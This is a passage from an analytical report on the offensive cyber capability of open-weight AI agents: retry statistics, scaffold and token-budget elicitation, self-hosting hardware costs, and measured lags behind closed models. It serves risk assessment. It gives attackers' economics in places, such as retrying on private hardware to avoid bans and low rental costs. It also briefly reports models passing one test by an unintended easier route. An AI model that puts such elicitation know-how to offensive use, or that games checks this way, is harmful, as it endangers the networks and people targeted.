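The term (1 − p)^k is the probability that all k attempts fail. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, ten attempts all fail with probability 0.9^10, or about 35%. The agent therefore succeeds at least once about 65% of the time, without any improvement in the model.

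The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. They are not if the agent makes the same mistake every time or if one attempt changes the conditions of the next. Sperisen and colleagues saw a model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on the target. An evaluator who forgets to reset the machine between attempts will therefore overestimate what the agent can do from scratch.

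The second assumption is that someone can recognise success. Otherwise, a user with ten candidate answers has to pick one blindly and is back to a 10% chance. Hacking often meets this condition, because an attacker who gains access to a file knows it at once. Someone who writes ten fraudulent emails has to send them to learn which one works.

It is also wrong to put a benchmark's average score into the formula. Suppose an agent averages 10% because it solves half the tasks 20% of the time and the other half never. Ten attempts will solve about 89% of the first half and none of the second, for a total of 45% instead of 65%. Evaluators avoid this error by running each task many times and calculating task by task. With n runs, c of them successful, the estimate for k attempts is:

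pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n, so the fraction is the share of those choices with no success. For a task with three successes in 12 runs, pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%. A report that mentions five attempts per task needs to state whether it counts a task as solved when at least one of the five succeeds or averages over all five. If the agent solves a task 30% of the time, the first method gives 83% and the second gives 30%.

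Self-hosted users can benefit more from repeated attempts than customers of a closed model, who face rate limits and possible bans. If each failed attempt in the 10% example carried a 20% risk of a permanent ban, the chance of success within ten attempts would fall from 65% to 34%. On private hardware, only computing power and patience limit the number of attempts, unless the target sets its own limit. A login page may lock after a few wrong passwords, for example. Unlimited retrying therefore mainly helps with work that the attacker can do on a private copy, such as analysing a program.

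### What eight hours of computing added

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker with little money could improve an open-weight agent without outside help. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a 2024 model, and allowed it 20 turns per attempt. The main test was 36 "capture the flag" challenges from a competition for high-school students. In each challenge, the agent had to find a hidden string. It solved 58% of them in a single attempt, on average.

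The Princeton-led team then tried five kinds of improvement: more attempts, more turns per attempt, prompts that the model rewrote after each failure, a workflow that the model redesigned, and further training on the model's own successful runs. The further training changes the model's weights, so it isn't a scaffold effect. The best method improved performance by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 58% to a little over 81%, within eight hours on one H100, a data-centre processor, at a cost of under $36.

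Most of that gain came from having more chances. After ten attempts, plain repetition left about 7.0 of the 36 tasks unsolved, and rewriting the prompt after each failure left 6.7. (If all the tasks had been equally hard, the formula would have predicted almost none left after plain repetition.) Wei and colleagues rank prompt rewriting as the method with the highest risk potential. It did solve tasks in fewer attempts, but after ten it was less than one task ahead.

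The redesigned workflow is better evidence about the scaffold itself, because it helped within a single attempt. Two rounds of redesign cut average failures from 16.2 to 13.2 and output-format errors from 2.9 to zero. Seven more rounds brought no further improvement.

Extra turns helped much less on harder problems. Going from 10 turns to 30 reduced failures on the 36 school-level tasks from 18.7 to 15.1. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from more advanced competitions, failures fell from 38.0 to 37.5. With 30 turns, the Cybench agent ran out of turns half as often, but failures from malformed output rose from 5.8 to 14.7. In one 60-turn run on a school-level task, the agent repeated itself from the fifth turn to the end.

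If an attacker can't reset the target, only the first attempt counts, and most of the advantage of repeated attempts disappears. Wei and colleagues recommend assessing targets that can be reset separately from those that can't. Their exact percentage probably doesn't apply to current models, which already solve easy puzzles on the first attempt, but their recommendation to test an agent after improving it with a small amount of compute still holds. The team deliberately kept its methods simple.

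### What a larger token budget adds

The effect of a larger token budget depends on how the agent uses the extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that hit its token limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench tasks. When the researchers modelled success at different budgets, they found that a much larger one would have made a negligible difference, because the model had been using its tokens unproductively.

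Other agents improve a lot with a larger token budget. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study of the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex that reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The length of task the model completed half the time, measured by how long human experts take, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Part of this rise may come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget, because rerunning only the failures can never lower a score. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found no plateau in performance on cyber ranges as budgets grew. The effect also depends on the type of work. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets raised scores on Cybench, by different amounts for different models, but did not meaningfully improve scores on a defensive benchmark.

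An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them for one long run or several short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two on four benchmarks, at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. If ten fresh attempts are compared with one more, each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best, so the odds are ten to one that the best is among the ten. Those odds correspond to 400 Elo points, so fresh attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. A single run can gain faster than that because the agent builds on its earlier work, but this advantage fades, and beyond some point starting again uses the tokens better. A test with only one long run per task can therefore underestimate an attacker who has the same budget and starts over.

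*Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026), published on Lebovic's site Dual Use, reports results on ten penetration-testing scenarios at both 5 million and 25 million tokens, which lets readers see the effect of budget. (A penetration test is an attack carried out to find a system's weaknesses.) The agent has to find and exploit real flaws that Lebovic's team had discovered, including one that allowed account takeover at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so a model could not have memorised them. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6 but worse than the newer Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that SRLabs ran on a laptop, beat Opus 4.6 in some scenarios.

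Ten scenarios are too few to rank models that score close together, but comparing results at the two budgets still helps explain failures in individual scenarios. If an agent fails at 5 million tokens and repeatedly succeeds at 25 million, the smaller budget was probably insufficient. If it fails at both, the cause may be the model or the scaffold.

### Why did the agent fail?

Under-elicitation means that a test has not drawn out a model's full ability. A run may fail because the model has weak security skills, because it plans poorly over a long task, or because the scaffold got in the way. For example, GLM-5.2 did well on Irregular's short tasks but completed none of its multi-stage scenarios. Weak planning is the natural explanation, but an agent on a long task also depends on how the scaffold handles memory, and you can't separate the two effects by testing with only one scaffold.

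The evaluator first reads the logs to see how the agent failed. Wei and colleagues used simple rules to sort failures automatically: the agent overflowed its context window, broke the output format, repeated one command, submitted wrong answers or ran out of turns. The evaluator can then change one thing at a time.

| Suspected cause | What to change, with the same weights | Result that supports the suspicion |
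|---|---|---|
| Weak security skill | Set one short step of the task, with all the necessary files | The agent still fails, though its tool calls work and it has tokens left |
| Weak planning | Supply a plan, or set the steps one by one | The agent completes the steps separately but not together |
| Poor scaffold | Use a second scaffold, with no extra security information | The agent now succeeds |
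| Budget too small | Continue the runs that were still making progress at the limit | The agent finishes the task |

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) took a similar approach to data-handling tasks by varying how much of the work the scaffold did. The models tied when the scaffold handled every step that could go wrong, but their scores differed when they did everything themselves. In that setup, the weakest models' scores reflected both bad decisions and a mechanical failure to write out the final records. Another version, in which the scaffold wrote the file and the model only made the decisions, separated these two causes.

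Trying several scaffolds also reduces the risk of relying on one that suits the task badly. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) connected different scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, and concluded that a combination works better than any single one. A fair test of that claim has to give the single scaffold as many attempts and tokens as the whole combination, because running four scaffolds takes at least four attempts.

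### When to stop improving the scaffold

Evaluators can always try another prompt or tool. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, aims for about as much effort as a motivated attacker would make, but says that there is no clear boundary and that the right amount of effort is still an open question. Matching the attacker is sound as long as the evaluator describes the attacker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reviews one framework that ties elicitation to the resources of the expected attackers, and asks for more detail on those resources.

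Wei and colleagues propose a more practical rule, which is to raise the number of attempts and turns until the score stops rising and to publish the evidence that it has stopped. This works for an agent whose score levels off, as theirs did at 40 turns on the school-level tasks when it had a single attempt. If scores are still rising at the largest budget anyone has tried, the rule cannot work, and the evaluator has to stop at the budget of the attacker in the threat model and publish the whole curve of score against budget, so that readers considering an attacker with a larger budget can see the trend.

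Evaluators also need to test scaffold improvements on new tasks, because adjusting a scaffold until it solves a particular set of challenges may improve it only on those challenges. The Princeton-led team tuned its workflow on 54 tasks and measured the result on the other 36. When comparing two models, evaluators should put the same effort into tuning the scaffold for each, or the comparison will favour the model they know better.

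After a model's weights are released, people will try scaffolds the evaluator didn't test, and if one works better, the developer can't respond by tightening filters. A pre-release score just below a danger threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe to release. The score should be below the threshold by at least as much as better scaffolds have raised the scores of similar models. On CyberGym, GLM-5.1's scores with two different scaffolds were 15 points apart.

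## What hardware and money does it take to run such an agent?

A scaffold runs on almost any computer, but the model needs far more computing resources, especially memory. The model generates text one token at a time and has to read its weights again for each token, so the weights should be in memory that the processor can read quickly.

### How much memory a model needs

The space that the weights take up follows from their number and their precision:

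gigabytes for the weights ≈ billions of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 20 billion parameters at 4 bits each takes 20 × 4 ÷ 8 = 10 GB. At 16 bits it would take 40 GB. Real 4-bit files are slightly larger than this calculation gives, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, allows 8% extra.

The model also needs memory to store intermediate results for every token in its context, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. For the kind of model that fits on a gaming card, Epoch AI's estimates come to about 7 GB for a context of 8,000 tokens and 16 GB for 20,000, plus 2 GB for the supporting software. A 24 GB gaming card can therefore hold the 20-billion-parameter model with the shorter context, which takes about 19 GB in total, but not with the longer one, which takes about 28 GB.

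Agents fill their context quickly. An agent whose history grows by 2,000 tokens a turn reaches 8,000 tokens on its fourth turn. At 200,000 tokens, the same estimates give about 160 GB of working memory, 16 times as much as the weights. Newer designs need much less, and a scaffold can summarise old turns, but someone whose graphics card has little memory still has to choose between a bigger model and a longer context.

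Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is at the other extreme. Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face in November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). A Chinese news report, IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, says the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and ranks first among open-weight models and 13th overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on real users' agent sessions. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by further training Kimi K3, and its model card for that model, *Kimi K3*, gives the same size.

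At 4 bits, the formula gives 2,800 × 4 ÷ 8 = 1,400 GB. *Skymizer and MiTAC run 2.8 trillion parameter AI model on server* (Vietnam Investment Review, 2026), a press release from the hardware makers, reports that the K3 weights actually take up about 1,560 GB. No gaming card has nearly that much memory.

### Why a mixture-of-experts model needs all its weights

Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that most of its parameters belong to separate blocks called experts. It has 896 experts, and a routing component picks 16 of them for each token. Processing one token uses 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. But the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them available.

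The total number of parameters determines how much storage the model needs, while the number used for each token largely determines its speed. At 4 bits each, 104 billion parameters take up 52 GB. If all of that had to be read for each token from a drive that reads 7 GB a second, each token would take more than seven seconds.

In practice, people spread the weights over several kinds of memory. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed copies of open models, describes in its guide *Kimi K2* an older Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, compressed to 245 GB. The model runs at around 5 tokens a second on a computer with one 24 GB gaming card and 256 GB of ordinary memory, which holds the experts. For a later version, Unsloth says the only firm requirement is that disk space, ordinary memory and graphics memory total at least 247 GB, though a machine that relies mostly on disk will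 be much slower.

### From tokens per second to hours

Generating a million output tokens takes a little over nine hours at 30 tokens a second and about 56 hours at 5 tokens a second.

Many agent runs write far less than that. The 100-turn agent in the earlier budget example wrote 50,000 tokens, which takes 28 minutes at the higher speed and almost three hours at the lower one. Reading also takes time. The inference program processes the 200,000 tokens of history only once if it keeps its working memory between turns, but otherwise it has to process more than 10 million.

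Electricity is a minor expense. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090 gaming card at 575 watts, so running it at full power for nine hours uses about 5 kilowatt-hours, which costs a dollar or two at typical household prices.

### What each class of machine can run

| Machine | Memory available to the model | What fits in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming card or good laptop | Often 24–32 GB | Models of up to about 27–40 billion parameters at 4 bits, with a short context |
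| Workstation | From about 128 GB to about 750 GB | gpt-oss-120b (about 60 GB); Kimi K2.6 at 2 bits (350 GB); Kimi K3 in a copy labelled 1-bit (594 GB) |
| Rented server with eight data-centre processors | 1.1 TB or more | Kimi K3 at 2.5 bits, or at its original 4 bits on the largest servers |

The upper limits in the first row are Epoch AI's figures for the RTX 4090 and the RTX 5090. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model that SRLabs ran on a laptop, fits within the higher limit. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so it runs faster than a model of the same size that uses all of them.

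Workstations can now hold models that recently needed a data centre. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* describes a trillion-parameter model that takes 610 GB at full precision and 350 GB at 2 bits. Unsloth claims it generates more than 40 tokens a second on machines with 350 GB of memory. Unsloth also says that Kimi K3 can run on an Nvidia DGX Station, or on a Mac Studio connected to a second device with 128 GB. Only the copy labelled 1-bit, which takes about 594 GB, fits on these machines, since the 2-bit copy takes 861 GB.

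QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a compressed version of Kimi K3 that fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 processors, which have about 1,130 GB of memory in total. The weights take at least 875 GB, which leaves at most 250 GB for a context that QuantTrio says is around 700,000 tokens. Another compressed version, qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF*, runs on eight older H100s plus 2 TB of ordinary memory. The original 4-bit weights need a bigger machine, and Dell's copy of Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face lists a server with Nvidia B300 processors as compatible.

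These compressed copies are of K3, but K3.1 Pro has the same number of parameters, so its compressed copies should need about as much memory.

### What compression does to a long task

Running Kimi K3 at 4 bits doesn't reduce its quality, because Moonshot trained it to work at that precision and released it in that form. Versions below 4 bits do lose quality. Unsloth says that its 2-bit copy reaches about 90% accuracy and is 45% smaller. qtum compares its versions by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token. Neither figure comes from a test of long tool-using tasks, so an evaluator can't use them to determine how much of K3's hacking ability remains at 2 bits.

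Small losses could add up over a long task. An agent that needs 100 correct steps in a row finishes 37% of its runs if it gets each step right 99% of the time, but only 13% if it gets each step right 98% of the time. Real agents often correct their mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but it shows why a compressed model could do well on short questions and noticeably worse as an agent. Running the same agent tasks on the 4-bit and 2-bit copies, with the same scaffold and budget, would test this directly.

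### What small models did in TrustedSec's test

TrustedSec's April 2026 test used six mostly small models, run on a local server through Ollama, the inference program that Willison also used. Five had between 24 and 32 billion parameters, small enough to fit on one gaming graphics card at 4 bits per parameter. The sixth, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, had about 87 billion.

TrustedSec tested the models on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop for security training. The one-sentence system prompt described the model as a penetration tester. The model had two tools, one for sending web requests and one for encoding text, and had to exploit a flaw within five or ten turns. TrustedSec ran each model 100 times on each of eight challenges, for 4,800 runs in total.

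| Model | Pass rate | Average time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 98.5% | 68 seconds |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 97.5% | 92 seconds |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | 95.6% | 23 seconds |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 92.0% | 50 seconds |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 86.5% | 19 seconds |
| Qwen3 32B | 85.4% | 259 seconds |

The largest model came fourth, so size did not predict success. Fitting into memory wasn't enough either. TrustedSec had dropped three other small models, including the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, because they couldn't produce reliable tool calls.

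Almost every failed run ended because the model ran out of turns, and only seven ended in technical errors. The weaker models tended to repeat an approach that had already failed. Qwen3 32B, for example, could not work out from an error message why the shop was rejecting its input. Qwen3-Coder could describe how to view another customer's basket, but often kept requesting its own.

The pass rates probably overstate the models' skill in some respects. All six models already knew about Juice Shop from their training, and a real target would be less familiar. The automatic checks looked for certain text in the shop's response, without checking how the model had obtained it. In one of the eight challenges, models passed 98.5% of the time by logging in through an easier route, and never carried out the attack the challenge was meant to test.

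Qwen3.5 failed all 256 attempts at three challenges that required extracting data from the shop's database step by step, and TrustedSec removed those challenges from the final set. It concludes that none of the models could do such work, but it reports extraction figures only for Qwen3.5. The setup may have contributed to the failures. The context was limited to about 8,000 tokens, and TrustedSec suspects that the lack of memory management caused them. A better scaffold on the same hardware might do more, so these failures are weak evidence that small models can't do this work. The high scores are better evidence that a model running on one gaming card can exploit simple, well-known flaws.

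### How long frontier performance takes to reach a gaming card

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models that can run on a single gaming graphics card match the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Comparing trends on four measures, it found an average lag of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 12.4 in LM Arena, where users vote on answers. On GPQA-Diamond, OpenAI's o1 scored 75% in December 2024, and EXAONE 4.0 32B, an open model from LG small enough to run on an RTX 5090, scored 74% in July 2025.

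The data end in August 2025. If the lag has stayed the same, a model running on a gaming card in November 2026 can match the frontier models of some point between November 2025 and May 2026 on measures like these. Open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier, trailing it by an average of four months since January 2026 according to Epoch AI, although that figure uses a different index.

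The lag is probably longer for agents. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. Its estimate also assumes a context of 8,000 tokens. With 20,000 tokens, the largest model that fits on an RTX 5090 drops from about 40 billion parameters to about 25 billion. Exam questions and user votes also don't test whether a model can follow a plan for 100 turns. But the lag can be short on some agent tasks, since Qwen3.6-35B-A3B beat Claude Opus 4.6 in some of Lebovic's hacking scenarios.

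### Is hardware a real barrier?

Most people's own computers can't run the strongest open-weight models. IT之家 notes a wide gap between being able to download K3.1 Pro and being able to run it at home. But anyone with a credit card can rent a server. Wei and colleagues put eight hours on one H100 at under $36, or about $4.50 an hour. At that rate, a server with eight H100s costs $36 an hour. If it ran Kimi K3 at 30 tokens a second, a million output tokens would cost around $330, and the 50,000 tokens of the 100-turn example around $17. Prices and speeds vary, and a server can run several agents at once, which lowers the cost of each. Even if this estimate is several times too low, an individual criminal could afford a few serious attempts.

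Setting up the server takes some skill, though less than it used to. For example, qtum's page includes ready-made commands for starting the model and connecting it to an agent.

But renting a server, unlike running a model at home, involves a third party. The cloud company doesn't normally read the output of its customers' models, but it has the customer's account and payment record, controls the machine, and may check the customer's identity. If a victim traces an attack to the server's address and complains, the company can shut the server down. The company has much less to notice if the agent only analyses a copy of a program and never contacts a target.

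Hardware also limits how much an attacker can do. One gaming card generating 30 tokens a second produces about 2.6 million tokens a day, enough for at most 50 runs of the 100-turn agent. Those are plenty of runs for studying one program but far too few for attacking thousands of companies at once. An attacker who wants the strongest model, complete privacy and high volume has to own servers, which is realistic for a state agency or a wealthy criminal group but not for most individuals.

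## How far do open-weight agents trail closed models at cyberattack?

In July 2026 AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattack. AISI argues that this gap gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models time to prepare before attackers can download an equally capable model without filters. Most later estimates fall in the same range. But all the estimates depend on how the evaluator decides that two models are equally capable, and many come from tests on simulated networks that nobody is defending.

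### How to compute a lag in months

To measure the lag, an evaluator runs the open-weight model on a set of tasks, finds the closed model with the most similar score, and counts the time between their release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. On AISI's short tasks, it scored about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) gives the gap as 4.3 months.

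Often no closed model exactly matches an open-weight model's capability. Clark places DeepSeek V4-Pro between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI treats it as comparable to Opus 4.5, which puts it five months behind. If AISI had matched it to GPT-5 instead, the same test results would have given a lag of about eight months.

The figure also goes out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 was 4.3 months behind on the day of its release and 5.3 months behind a month later, because its weights don't change. The lag of the best open-weight model therefore rises steadily until a better one comes out, and then drops. An estimate that uses the release date measures the lag at its lowest.

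Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026, brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had measured. GLM-5.2 came out two months later but matched a model from before the jump. AISI says its result doesn't predict whether future open-weight models will make the same jump.

Refusals can make closed models look less capable than they are. Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026) tests whether agents can find and patch bugs in open-source software, and it counts a refusal as a failure. In its results of 5 November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest closed models in the world, scored 41%, while the open-weight Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75% and 74%. Astra spent only about four minutes on the average task, a third of the time that the higher-scoring GPT-6 Sol took, so it probably refused many of them. To measure a lag in capability, evaluators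 need to run closed models with their filters off, as CAISI does.

### A common scale for different tests

CAISI also needed a way to compare models that had not all taken the same tests. It borrowed item response theory from the study of exams, where researchers use one set of results to estimate both how able each student is and how hard each question is. In CAISI's version, the probability that a model solves a task is:

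p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit the models' scores.

Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(θ − δ), so a given rise in ability multiplies the odds on every task by the same amount. CAISI's charts use a scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. A model with a 50% chance of success has odds of 1 to 1, so a 400-point gain raises its odds to 10 to 1, which is a chance of 10/11, or about 91%.

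| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after a gain of 400 points | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 10 to 99 | 9% |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 90 to 1 | 99% |

The model improves by the same amount in every row, but its success rate rises by 43 percentage points on one task and by 8 or 9 on others. A benchmark made up mostly of very easy or very hard tasks will therefore hide most of the difference between two models.

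The scale also makes it possible to separate a lag in time from a gap in ability:

lag in months ≈ gap in points ÷ points that closed models gain per month

A shrinking lag can mean that open-weight models are catching up, or only that open-weight and closed models are both improving faster. To use invented numbers, if open-weight models are 400 points behind and closed models gain 50 points a month, the lag is eight months. If both then gain 100 points a month, the lag falls to four months, even though open-weight models are still 400 points behind.

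CAISI chose this form of the theory because it is simple and predicts scores well, but it assumes that a single number can describe a model's cyber ability, which doesn't always fit the results. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 57.2% to 40.7% on ExploitBench, but GPT-5.5 led by 70.5% to 65.6% on CTF-Archive, CAISI's set of hacking puzzles. The lead on the puzzles is small enough to be chance, but Mythos Preview should have led clearly on both if a single number described each model's ability. An open-weight model that is good at puzzles and bad at building exploits would get one overall lag that is wrong for both skills.

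### What AISI measured in July 2026

AISI's 70 short tasks cover skills such as finding vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit someone with one to three years in security, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, each limited to 2.5 million tokens.

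GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. The match is least certain at the expert level, which has only eight tasks, so each one counts for 12.5 percentage points. AISI repeated the comparison on its full set of 96 tasks with a different budget, 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed models.

The other test was a cyber range called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it. Most models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where it stalled.

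| | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Closest closed model on the 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, 5 months older |
| Closest closed model on The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |
| Estimated cost of a 100-million-token run | $46 | $1.19 |

AISI's headline figure of four to seven months holds for GLM-5.2 on both tests, but for V4-Pro only on the short tasks. On the cyber range, V4-Pro must have been more than seven months behind the frontier, because Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older than V4-Pro and was not among the best closed models at cyberattack.

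AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has far fewer of them than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. Still, a range is much closer to a real intrusion than the short tasks are. For someone worried about agents that attack networks without help, seven months is probably the better figure for GLM-5.2.

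AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The later estimate of four to seven months is some evidence of narrowing, but not strong evidence, because the two ranges overlap and the later one is based on two models. AISI also saw rapid progress among closed models up to February 2026, which can shorten the lag without reducing the gap in ability.

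### What the difference in price means

A 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. On short tasks that both models in each pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

An attacker could therefore buy about 71 V4-Pro runs for the price of one Opus run, though repeating the attack won't help if the agent always gets stuck at the same step. The attacker could instead spend the money on one longer run. In AISI's study of seven models on its ranges, each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same amount of progress. Open-weight models would thus trail by somewhat less at equal cost than at equal token counts, though nobody has shown that the trend continues to the seven billion tokens that $85 would buy from DeepSeek.

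These are the developers' advertised API prices, and AISI itself ran the open-weight models through other providers. Self-hosting may cost more per token.

### Kimi K3 and its one success in ten

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published on 23 July and updated on 12 August, reports that K3 reached step 17 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work.

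The 32 steps begin with scouting the network and exploiting a website, and end with attacking the company's software supply chain and stealing data. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that the later steps take longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. Reaching step 17 is therefore less than half of the work, and moving from step 11 to step 17 is a bigger advance than completing six early steps.

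On ExploitBench, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. (CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4% two weeks earlier, and the joint assessment doesn't explain the change, but K3 is ahead either way.) K3 earned its points on the benchmark's lower levels. In none of the 41 tasks did it reach the top level, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The most capable models reached it in 20 tasks on average. K3 may still be able to do it occasionally, since a model that can do 7% of such tasks would have a 5% chance of failing all 41. But the result rules out a success rate close to that of the best closed models on this kind of target.

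K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten runs on the range. The institutes conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access. One success is enough to show that the attack is possible, but it is very poor evidence of how often it would work.

To find the lowest plausible success rate, we ask how small the true rate p could be before even one success in ten became surprising. The usual standard for a 95% interval allows 2.5% on each side:

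1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.025, so p ≈ 0.3%

For the highest plausible rate, we ask how large p could be before getting only one success, or none, became equally surprising:

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9 = 0.025, so p ≈ 45%

After ten runs, the true success rate could still be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. An attacker who made ten more runs would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding at least once at the lower rate and a chance of over 99% at the higher rate.

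The comparison with closed models is firmer. Four closed models had completed The Last Ones in earlier tests, the best two in six and seven of their ten attempts. If K3 and the best closed model had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large in the closed model's favour, one success against seven, would occur only about 1% of the time. The average step reached is even more informative because it also counts progress in failed runs.

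The institutes don't give K3's lag in months, and it depends on what counts as catching up. AISI reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview, a closed model, was the first to complete The Last Ones. K3 first completed it about three months later, but still trailed the leading closed models on the average number of steps completed.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes similar progress on different tasks. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model had solved any scenario in Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks. Closed models first solved some in early 2026, and K3 did so that summer. Irregular found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, better at keeping track of an attack and at recovering when an approach failed. Irregular cautiously suggests that the gap between open-weight and frontier models may be shrinking on some long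 tasks.

### The study that Wired reported

On 9 November 2026 Wired reported that a DeepSeek model had come close to one of OpenAI's restricted models at breaking into simulated company networks. The study came from Vals AI, the company behind CyberBench. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes the study's two scenarios. In one, the agent had to get into a corporate network through a public website. In the other, it had to compromise one company's network and use it to reach another's. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners, achieved about 81% of the objectives, and the DeepSeek model achieved 73%.

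The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* specifies that these percentages are averages over the two scenarios. In the two-company scenario, where the attack had to continue from one network into another, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek achieved 21 (68%). If the average gives both scenarios equal weight, the models were about level in the simpler, single-network scenario, with OpenAI's model scoring about 75% and DeepSeek about 78%. AISI's July results showed a similar pattern, with a shorter lag on short tasks than on the range.

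In the study, DeepSeek scored below GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a closed model of the same period, but the results can't show how many months it trails closed models. To estimate that, Vals AI would have to test older closed models on the same two networks and find one that scores about 73%. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak may also not have been the best closed model for the comparison. Four days before Wired's report, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that it called a major advance. Mediafax quotes Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, warning that American laboratories may have stronger unreleased systems.

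In the study, an attempt with the open-weight model DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 in tokens, compared with $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

### Do later results change the estimate?

Estimates from the second half of 2026 stay close to AISI's. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) bases its estimate for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reports a US government estimate of about four months for the same model. In December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited AISI's work and put the lag of open-weight releases at four to six months, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026).

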